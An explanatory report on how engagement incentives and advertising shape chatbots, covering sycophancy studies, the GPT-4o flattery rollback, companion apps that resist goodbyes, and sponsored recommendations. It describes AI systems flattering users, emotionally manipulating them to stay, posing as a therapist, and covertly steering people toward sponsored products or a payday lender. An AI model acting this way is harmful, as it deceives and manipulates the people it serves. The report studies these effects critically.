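*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta also trained its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be more engaging. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also selected training examples by predicting whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In week-long trials, seven of eight new versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. But the share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% to 5.8%, so people may have talked more partly because the product was better.

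### When approval and accuracy conflict

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw. An answer that points out the flaw scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for predicted approval, while one that praises the plan scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 80% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70. Changing the weights can therefore make a chatbot flatter users even if nobody intended it to.

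How often people prefer flattery is less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In one of them, HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. That gap of 10.6 percentage points was the largest of the three, and the smallest was 1.5. Much of the preference was also harmless, since people liked agreement when they were right.

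The preference datasets differed most over claims that deserved correction. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a dataset that sampled raters from five countries to capture their differing values, raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Whom a company asks, and how, can therefore affect how much it trains its model to flatter users.

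### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. Users soon complained that it praised them extravagantly. One wrote on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

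By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong with GPT‑4o. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. It had combined several changes that each looked good separately, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

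OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. Managers gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision the company later called wrong. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good.

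OpenAI was best placed to judge the role of the thumbs signal, but it gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so its account is an informed guess. The episode resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' model of feeds, in which a well-meaning company mistakes users' immediate reactions for their real interests. OpenAI did withdraw a version that had done well in its user trial, but the complaints were loud and public, and a milder shift towards flattery might not have provoked any.

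### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Overt flattery appears to have declined since then. Kirgis and colleagues audited ChatGPT by holding long simulated conversations with it and scoring its replies for praise and sycophancy, with a maximum score of 3. The average was 1.66 with GPT-4o and 0.78 with its successor, GPT-5 (cited in Klem and Peters, 2026, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*).

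Subtler forms remain common. Klem and Peters gave four 2026 assistants 1,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. They checked whether each answer validated the author, softened its criticism or accepted the author's framing. They also described another 1,000 conflicts from both sides, to see whether an assistant would tell each party in turn that they were not at fault. These are the overall rates of sycophancy in the consumer apps and through the direct connections that software developers use:

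| Assistant | Consumer app | Developer access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic in their apps than through developer access. Companies may be instructing their apps to sound warmer, but the study could not identify the cause. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which relied mainly on developer access and so may have understated the sycophancy the public encounters. The measured rates probably overstate the problem, however, since softening a criticism can be ordinary tact. Sycophancy on the two-sided test is harder to excuse. ChatGPT did 24 percentage points worse on that test in its app, while DeepSeek did 39 points better in its app.

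Memory and personalisation may increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

Chatbot sycophancy shows no sign of a steady rise. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but the imbalance showed no significant trend after 2024.

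### What users prefer, and what it does to them

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that people like flattery. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

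Compared with the other group, people who chatted with the flattering version considered themselves 25% more in the right about the conflict and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 62% and 28%.

These comparisons had no neutral chatbot. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the "non-sycophantic" version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the preference for the sycophantic version may be a dislike of being scolded, and the scolding may explain some of the gap in willingness to apologise by making people more willing. The experiment also recorded only intentions stated after one conversation. It didn't measure how many people returned to the chatbot or made peace with the other person.

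Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one and with no chatbot. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, on matters such as investing, saving and sharing money. For each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then in most cases chatted for up to four minutes before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected it to push them apart. Participants seem to have used the chatbot's information and discounted its flattery.

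With the more flattering version, 77% of the arguments supported the user, and the benefit nearly disappeared. Participants found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

The two sets of results are compatible. People may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that condemns them, without wanting more agreement than current models already give. If so, competition for users' approval would keep chatbots about as sycophantic as they are now, which is enough to worsen people's decisions. Short chats about money can't show whether the same is true for someone who talks to a chatbot every night about a failing marriage.

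### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when users try to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in short conversations on six apps, ended each conversation with a stock farewell, and collected 200 replies per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation. The most common kind implied that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot claimed to be lonely, hinted that the user would miss something, or described physically holding the user back.

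The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs as a wellness product, had none. The business model may not explain this difference, because Chai carried advertising and had openly trained on engagement, yet had the lowest rate of the other five. The audit also can't show that companies planned these replies, because users write many of the characters on some of these apps and may have intended them to be clingy.

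The researchers had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who got the teaser "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, differences of 1.0 and 1.3 standard deviations. The other four tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It made people more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than those who got a polite farewell.

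In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Anger also led users to send extra messages, which a company that counted only messages would record as engagement.

The extra time was less than a minute and a half, and participants were paid to talk to an unfamiliar chatbot. Unlike "goodbye and take care", a promise of "one more thing" also invites a reply. These experiments can't show whether such tactics make people dependent on an app or bring them back the next day.

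Some of these tactics might drive people away. In a further study, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the chatbot "grabbed" the user's arm and 70 after it begged them to stay. After the teaser it was 43, about the same as after the neutral reply. People rated the teaser as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but a company that tested all five tactics and measured only time spent and cancellations would probably keep it.

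### Will chatbots repeat the history of social media?

People who expect chatbots to follow social media in optimising for engagement can cite how chatbots are trained. Companies already collect approval and usage data and use it to help choose new versions, and some companion apps have optimised for longer conversations.

A subscription weakens this incentive. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company 1 cent. Someone who gets 300 replies a month leaves it with $17, and someone who gets 900 leaves it with $11. A social network can show more ads to a heavy user, but this company just pays for more computing. (Advertising inside chatbots would change the sum.)

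The company still gains if heavy users stay subscribed for longer. If the lighter user stays 10 months and the heavier one 18, the first is worth $170 and the second $198. In Chai's trial, the filter that lengthened conversations also raised retention, which suggests that this can happen in companion apps. A general assistant may be different, because someone with a tax question has reason to value a short conversation, and so does a company that pays for every reply.

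Easy switching helps only if users can recognise bad advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people described the flattering and critical chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. If users can't tell the difference, an honest company could lose customers to a flattering rival. Companions are also harder to replace than assistants, since switching means leaving a particular character. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, some users reported something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. The comparison with social media is therefore stronger for companion apps than for general assistants.

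### Character.AI

Character.AI, one of the best-known companion platforms, lets people create characters and talk to them. Families have sued the company, alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, and American states and foreign regulators have opened investigations, as The News International (2026) noted in its report on the company's bankruptcy auction. According to a filing by state attorneys general, consumer groups that tested the platform found a chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised users that whatever they told it would stay private (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026).

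Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs.

If the allegations are true, they show that a companion app can do far worse harm than wasting users' time. They don't show that engagement optimisation caused the harm, since a chatbot can respond dangerously to a child in crisis without being trained to prolong conversations. The bankruptcy doesn't show that the market punishes harmful products either, because the company blamed its costs rather than a loss of customers and still had 21 million user accounts to sell. Its large and attached audience evidently didn't bring in enough money to cover those costs, which casts doubt on the assumption that engagement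 is as profitable for chatbots as it is for Facebook.

The platform may still become profitable under a new owner. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named a buyer that had bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and said the service would continue. Cash made up $24.7 million of the bid, or about $1.18 per account, so the new owner can profit on much lower revenue per user than a company that had to pay to develop the models.

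## Advertising inside AI assistants

Advertising gives an AI company a reason to want longer conversations. If each reply costs 1 cent and one reply in four carries an ad that earns 6 cents, a free user who gets 300 replies a month brings the company $1.50 after costs, and one who gets 900 brings it $4.50. Without ads, the same two users would cost it $3 and $9. Advertisers also become customers of the company, and they care which products the assistant recommends.

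### From Bing Chat to ChatGPT

Microsoft's Bing Chat already carried ads when Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied the practice in *GenAI Advertising*. The AI search company Perplexity began experimenting with ads in 2024, and Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus now have them too, according to *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website.

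In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). But on 16 January 2026 the company announced that it would test ads. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

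OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans have no ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads are labelled and appear separately from the answer. The company said it would not show ads to anyone it knew or predicted to be under 18, or place them near topics such as health and politics.

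OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) reported annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion, a figure that projects recent sales over a full year. In March the figure had been $100 million, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. By 22 October the programme had reached 89 countries (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026).

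The amount of advertising may also be growing. The first ads appeared at the bottom of an answer. In July OpenAI began testing placements shared by several advertisers, which increases the space for sale, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. In October it announced picture ads, starting with people waiting for ChatGPT to generate an image (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It has also said it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach users. None of this shows how many ads a typical user sees, but Google's search ads and social media's ad load grew in similar steps.

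Perplexity dropped its ads, citing users' trust. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay ad-free, and it mocked the idea of ads in AI in a Super Bowl commercial. Workshop Digital's *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads* notes that the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig quit and criticised the company's ads in a *New York Times* essay.

### What an ad can do to an answer

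Suppose someone asks an assistant which laptop to buy for editing video. An ad could make the advice less useful in three ways. The assistant might recommend a sponsor's laptop when another would suit the person better. It might give the same good advice but show a sponsored laptop underneath, so that the person suspects the advice and ignores it. Or the person might not mention a tight budget or a bad back, for fear that advertisers will use it, and so get advice that fits them less well.

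OpenAI's promise directly covers only the first of these. According to EconoTimes, a separate system chooses the ads. It turns the conversation into search queries and strings of numbers, looks for ads that match, and has a language model read the chat and nominate candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system then runs an auction. Keeping this system apart from the model that writes the reply makes it harder for an advertiser to affect the answer. But OpenAI could still later train the answering model in ways that happen to suit advertisers, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

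### Experiments with ads in the answer

Tests of ads placed inside chatbot answers have not had encouraging results. Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and had 179 people use it. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a disclosure in a corner of the screen. The software inferred each person's interests from the chat, picked one of ten relevant products at random, and prompted the language model to work it into the reply.

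Even with a disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no ads. Participants found answers with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When they learned that the chatbot had been putting ads in its answers, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

The higher ratings don't mean that the ads improved the advice. An answer that names a particular product can feel more useful than a general one even if the product is bad, and users didn't have to buy and use the products. As with sycophancy, users' ratings could mislead a company about the quality of its assistant's advice.

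In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report two experiments in which 2,012 participants picked an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants who used search chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, little more than the 20% expected if sponsorship had no effect. Among participants whose chatbot tried to persuade them, the figure was 61.2%, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce it. When the researchers told the model to hide its attempts to persuade, fewer than one participant in ten noticed them.

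*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that the chatbot's persuasion made no significant difference to whether participants kept their book or took $1 instead. This is only weak evidence that the steering was harmless, because people may prefer even a book they don't much like to $1. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were probably about as good as the others. Real sponsors are the sellers who can afford to pay, and they may be the ones with the highest prices.

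An earlier study tested that case by telling models that an airline was a sponsor and asking them to recommend a flight. Most of the 23 models favoured the sponsored flight, which cost about twice as much. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the two original models still available, both from OpenAI, and on ten open-weight models. The OpenAI models recommended the sponsored flight 53.0% of the time and the open-weight models 46.9%. The OpenAI models also promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

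When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, a simple defence, the rates fell to 0% and 1.0%. But people will only think to ask for one if they suspect the assistant of favouring somebody. The rates are also fragile, since Maier and colleagues found three hidden errors in their own software, each of which had shifted a result by tens of percentage points.

In all these experiments, researchers told the models to advertise. The results show that models usually follow such an instruction, so a lot depends on companies not giving it. The experiments don't show that ChatGPT's answers favour its advertisers. Qiu and Mei (2026) say in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that the main commercial systems keep a visible boundary between ads and answers, but they think the less visible kinds of influence matter more and remain poorly understood.

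### Trust and withheld information

There is less evidence about ads that don't change the assistant's answer. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites a March 2026 preprint by Qin, Lin and Zhang. In their experiment, users who asked for a particular product trusted the assistant less when it attached an advertising disclosure to that product, because the assistant seemed less neutral.

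This leaves companies in an awkward position, because honest labelling can reduce users' trust in them, whereas the participants in Tang and colleagues' study liked the unlabelled ads until they found out about them. Lower trust harms users only when it makes them doubt a good answer, since they benefit from being more sceptical of a biased one.

OpenAI reported in March that its ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that people seldom dismissed them. It gave no figures and didn't say what it measured. People might also keep trusting ChatGPT in general but take less notice of its shopping advice, and a general question about trust could miss that change.

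Companies can't easily replace such surveys with AI judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared pairs of chatbot answers that differed only in where the ad appeared. Even the most consistent of eight leading models reversed about a quarter of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. The models' choices also differed from people's, and people preferred different placements when the ad carried a disclosure.

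Ads may lead users to withhold information from AI assistants. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants by the research firm Zappi, in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. Respondents were only predicting their own behaviour, but they have some reason for caution. OpenAI can use past chats to choose ads, depending on the user's settings, and Meta uses conversations with its AI to target ads across its apps.

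### A model of ads and subscriptions

These harms have to be set against what the money pays for. Ji and colleagues analyse the trade-off with a mathematical model of a company that has no competitors and chooses the quality, advertising and price of each of its plans. Three quantities describe what a user gets:

- Supplied quality, *q*, is how good a service the company provides, including which AI model it uses and how many messages it allows.
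- Ad intensity, *a*, runs from 0 (no ads) to 1 (the most the service can carry).
- Effective quality is what is left for the user after the ads have done their damage, *q*(1 − *δa*).

The number *δ* is the share of quality lost at full ad intensity to biased answers, lost trust and withheld information combined. If *q* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.6, effective quality for the user at full ad intensity is 0.2.

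Users in the model differ in how much they value quality, *θ*, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user's net benefit is *θ* times effective quality, minus the price. Supplying quality costs the company *q*²/2 per user, so each improvement costs more than the last. Ads earn it *λqa* + *r*(*a* − *a*²/2). The first term rises with quality because the model assumes that a better assistant learns more about what the user wants to buy. The second term doesn't depend on quality.

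The company can't see how much each person values quality (*θ*), so a decent cheap plan would tempt keen users to switch down to it. To prevent this, a company that relies on subscriptions alone offers nothing useful to the half of people who value quality least.

The table applies the model's formulas to three users, using values from one of the paper's illustrations (*δ* = 0.6, *λ* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.15). One unit of value represents $100.

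| User | Plans on offer | Supplied quality | Ad intensity | Effective quality | Price | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual (*θ* = 0.5) | Subscriptions only | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| | With ads | 0.20 | 1 | 0.08 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Regular (*θ* = 0.75) | Subscriptions only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | $31.25 | $6.25 |
| | With ads | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.24 | $14.08 | $4.29 |
| Professional (*θ* = 0.9) | Subscriptions only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | $56.00 | $16.00 |
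| | With ads | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | $59.75 | $12.25 |

The casual user gains access to a service, though a poor one, because ad revenue now makes it worth providing. The regular user pays less than half as much as before but also gets less than half the effective quality, and is worse off overall. The professional sees no ads and gets the same service as before, but pays $3.75 more. Before the ads, switching down to the regular user's plan would have given the professional a net benefit of $13.75. That plan is now worth only about $8 to them, so the company can charge more for the top plan without losing them.

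In this example, about 42% of people gain, a third lose, and the rest get nothing useful either way. The losses are larger than the gains, so users as a group end up about 17% worse off. The company gains more than users lose.

The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows *δ* for a real assistant. It could be far below 0.6 for a labelled ad placed below an unchanged answer. The model implies that if ads did very little damage and paid well enough, the company would put them on every plan, including the most expensive.

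It also implies that as computing gets cheaper, the company supplies better quality, shows the same number of ads or fewer, and leaves no user worse off. The company's advertising revenue can still rise, because an ad beside a better answer is worth more. In one calculation, halving the cost of computing raised that revenue by 3.6%.

### Why a limit can beat a ban

Limiting ad intensity reduces the harm from ads, but also the revenue that makes casual users worth serving. Ji and colleagues work through a case in which ads are very harmful (*δ* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.5, *r* = 0.18). The middle columns below apply their formulas to a casual user with *θ* = 0.5.

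| Highest ad intensity allowed | Supplied quality, casual user | Effective quality, casual user | Average net benefit, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a ban) | 0 | 0 | $4.17 |
| 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.12 | $4.90 |
| 1 (no limit) | 0.50 | 0.05 | $3.16 |

With no limit on ads, the casual user gets a fairly capable assistant but loses 90% of its quality to ads. Under a limit of 0.78, the company supplies less quality, but the user keeps about 30% of it instead of 10% and ends up with more than twice as much. The limit also helps people on more expensive plans, because the company has to treat them better when the cheap plan is a good alternative. A ban on ads leaves the casual user with no service.

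Whether a limit helps users depends on its level. In the same example, a very strict limit leaves users worse off than a ban would, because it removes most of the money for basic service while some of the harm remains. With the values in the earlier table, tightening the limit slightly from 1 would make users as a group worse off. A regulator would need to know roughly how much harm the ads do before setting the limit.

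### What competition would change

OpenAI has competitors, unlike the company in the model. Ji and colleagues approximate competition by assuming that the company gives some weight to its users' benefit as well as its own profit. Subscriptions alone then reach more people (two-thirds instead of half if users' benefit gets half as much weight as profit), which leaves fewer for ads to bring in. Whatever the weight, when ads become more profitable, prices still fall on plans with some ads and rise on plans with none.

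This method leaves out the most obvious effect of competition, that people annoyed by ads can switch to another assistant. OpenAI seems to have worried about its rivals in December 2025, when Google's Gemini was gaining ground. It declared a "code red" and postponed advertising to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. It still introduced ads ten weeks later.

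An ad-free rival puts pressure on OpenAI only if it can afford to serve people who don't pay. If it has to limit free use severely, many people will prefer the assistant with ads. People also won't leave over biased advice if they don't notice it, and most participants in the book experiments didn't.

### Ads as a way to fund free access

OpenAI argues, with some force, that ads let more people use better AI with fewer limits. In the American survey described earlier, half of users would have given up all their AI tools for a month for $11.40 or less, which means few of those people would pay $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. Until now, investors and paying customers have covered the cost of serving them. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, if the ads succeed, the premium plans will no longer have to subsidise the free one completely.

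So far, ads cover little of the cost of ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so $1 billion a year in ad revenue comes to less than $1 per user. If a reply costs 1 cent, that would pay for about two replies a week. The average could rise a lot, because it includes people who pay to avoid ads and people in countries where the ads had only just arrived.

ChatGPT was free without ads for more than three years, so free access did not require ads while investors were willing to pay for it. The realistic alternative to ads is probably a free plan with tighter limits, which OpenAI offers to free users who opt out of ads. If OpenAI published the share of free users who choose that plan, it would be good evidence of how much people mind the ads.

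### Proposals to restrict chatbot ads

US Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven large AI companies about their advertising safeguards. In March 2026 he introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. OpenAI says it doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18, so for ChatGPT the ban would mainly make a voluntary policy a legal requirement.

*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* recommends compulsory disclosure of paid endorsements, a ban on advertising dangerous products such as cigarettes, and stronger rights for people over their own data. It also proposes that governments build public AI models that wouldn't depend on advertisers.

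Disclosure looks like the weakest of these remedies, since in the experiments many people missed the ads even when they were disclosed, or chose sponsored books anyway. A rule that kept paid content out of the answer would deal with the problem more directly. Regulators could check compliance by asking an assistant the same questions with its advertising instructions and data switched on and then off, and comparing the products it recommended. They would need access to the company's systems.

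## AI-targeted and AI-made advertising on existing platforms

Most online ads still appear in feeds, search results and web pages rather than in chatbots. Advertisers have long used software to choose who sees these ads, and they can now use it to write and draw them too.

### How AI enters each step

| Step | What the software does | In wide use since |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the viewer | Predicts who will click or buy | 2000s |
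| Setting the bid | Works out what each person's click is worth to the advertiser | 2010s |
| Making the ad | Writes text and generates pictures or video | 2023 |
| Testing variants | Shows several versions and moves money to the most successful | 2000s |

A shoe shop that advertises on Facebook or Google no longer needs to describe its customers or decide what to bid. It can set a budget and say that a sale is worth $20. If the software predicts that a person's click has a 2% chance of leading to a sale, it bids 40 cents for that click. If the chance is 5%, it bids $1.

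Only the third step needs generative AI, but cheap text and pictures also change the fourth because there is much more to test. In November 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz placed a test ad with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to his article in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta's Advantage+ tool suggested ten AI-made variants and offered to run them all. Mark Zuckerberg had said in May 2025 that Meta would be able to make and test about 4,000 versions of an ad.

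### The Warwick experiment on ad load and targeting

Two common complaints about these ads are that there are too many and that they follow people around. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, a University of Warwick working paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of changing the number of ads and their targeting. They recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, who installed a browser extension. For the first six weeks, the extension only recorded their activity. It then hid nearly all ads for one group. For another, it replaced each ad it could with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else, which removed the targeting but kept the number of ads the same. Each group had its own control group. The main test lasted six weeks, and the extension kept running for about 13 more.

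Hiding ads cut the ad load by 82%, but people spent only 6% more time on Facebook. That increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis. It became significant, though still small, when the researchers reduced the influence of a few very heavy users. They also cite an experiment inside Facebook that removed ads for a random 0.5% of all users over nine years and found similarly low sensitivity to ads. That experiment covered phones, where the browser extension could not hide ads.

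Removing the targeting had a larger effect. Ad clicks fell by 0.25 standard deviations. Time on Facebook did not change noticeably in the first six weeks, but over the full 19 weeks it was 13% lower, or 1.7 minutes a day. People may have gradually learned that the ads were no longer worth looking at.

The results suggest that Facebook could show more ads without losing many users. If doubling the ad load reduced the time people spend on Facebook by 7%, as a simple extrapolation implies, the company would show 86% more ads in total. But advertisers would probably pay less for each ad, and people who hardly notice fewer ads might still object to twice as many.

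Facebook also shows some people many more ads than others. Ads made up 12.8% of the average user's feed, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, and lasting differences between users accounted for 67% of the daily variation. The shares were similar on X and Reddit. Users predicted to be more sensitive to ads had an ad load nearly 2 percentage points lower than the rest. This is consistent with Facebook showing more ads to users who are less likely to leave, but doesn't prove that it does so deliberately. People whom advertisers pay more to reach also saw more ads. Age was the best predictor of ad load but explained less than 1% of the variation.

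### Would users be better off paying?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then simulated a version of Facebook that charged a monthly fee and showed no ads. Profits were about the same as with ads, but consumer surplus was lower. When the simulated users could choose between ads and a fee, about 17% paid.

The simulation bases its estimate of surplus on the payment each person wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks, rather than on time spent, which may be a poor measure of welfare because people can spend hours on things they regret. Neither hiding ads nor removing the targeting detectably changed the payment people wanted.

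If ads hardly reduce what Facebook is worth to people, free access with ads will nearly always leave users better off than a fee would. Suppose three people value Facebook at $10, $6 and $3 a month, with or without ads. With ads and no fee, their combined surplus is $19. A company that must charge everyone the same price earns most at $6, which two of them will pay. The person who values Facebook at $10 then has a surplus of $4, and the other two have none.

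The comparison of profits is less certain. The researchers assume that people would pay 5% of what they would demand to leave, so someone who wants $100 to give up Facebook would pay $5 to keep it. If the true share were 10%, users in the three-person example would still be better off with ads, but a subscription would bring in twice as much as it does at 5%.

Other objections are stronger than the one about time. As the experiment with TikTok and Instagram showed, people may demand money to leave an app they wish did not exist, because their friends are on it. The simulation counts a smaller network as a loss, but some of those people might be glad if a fee drove their friends away too. The measure could also miss harm from misleading ads, because people who don't realise that ads misled them have no reason to demand more money to give up Facebook once the ads are hidden.

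The simulation also assumes that the posts would stay the same. A company that sells ads earns more when people stay longer, and toxic posts can keep them there. *Essays on Economics of Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025) describes another experiment, in which hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook by about 10%, a bigger change than the one from hiding most of the ads. A companion survey experiment suggested that toxic posts can attract people while leaving them worse off, though the evidence on welfare was mixed. A subscription company would have less reason to show such posts, unless they also kept people subscribed.

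The objection about time does apply to targeting. The researchers suggest that users may benefit from targeted ads, because without them people clicked less and eventually spent less time on Facebook. But people valued the site about the same with or without targeting. The drop in clicks and time may mean that users missed useful ads, or that the untargeted ads were less tempting.

### Do AI-made ads get more clicks?

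The largest study of AI-made ads examined ads that the company Taboola placed on publishers' websites. The raw click rate was 0.76% for AI-made ads and 0.65% for human-made ones, according to MediaPost. *AI in disguise* reports that the rates were about equal when researchers compared AI-made and human-made pictures that the same advertiser ran in the same campaign on the same day. The AI-made pictures cost far less to make.

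AI pictures that did not look AI-made got the most clicks. A summary by the Technical University of Munich says that people thought roughly 59% of the AI ads might be human-made, and that small advertisers gained most from the tool. But nobody randomly assigned some pictures to look artificial, so the convincing ones may have done better because they were better pictures. MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones* dates the ads to the second half of 2023, and image generators have improved a lot since.

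Later results are mostly more favourable. The Decoder reports a field study on Google's display network in which ads made entirely by AI got 19% more clicks than human-made ones, while human-made ads that AI had modified did no better. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a specially designed AI system that also beat human designers. By contrast, Peruta's *Harvard Business Review* article *Research* (2026) reports a study of 3,000 American consumers in which AI ads did worse, even when people could not tell them from human-made ones. The studies used different tools and measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but AI ads evidently don't always do better.

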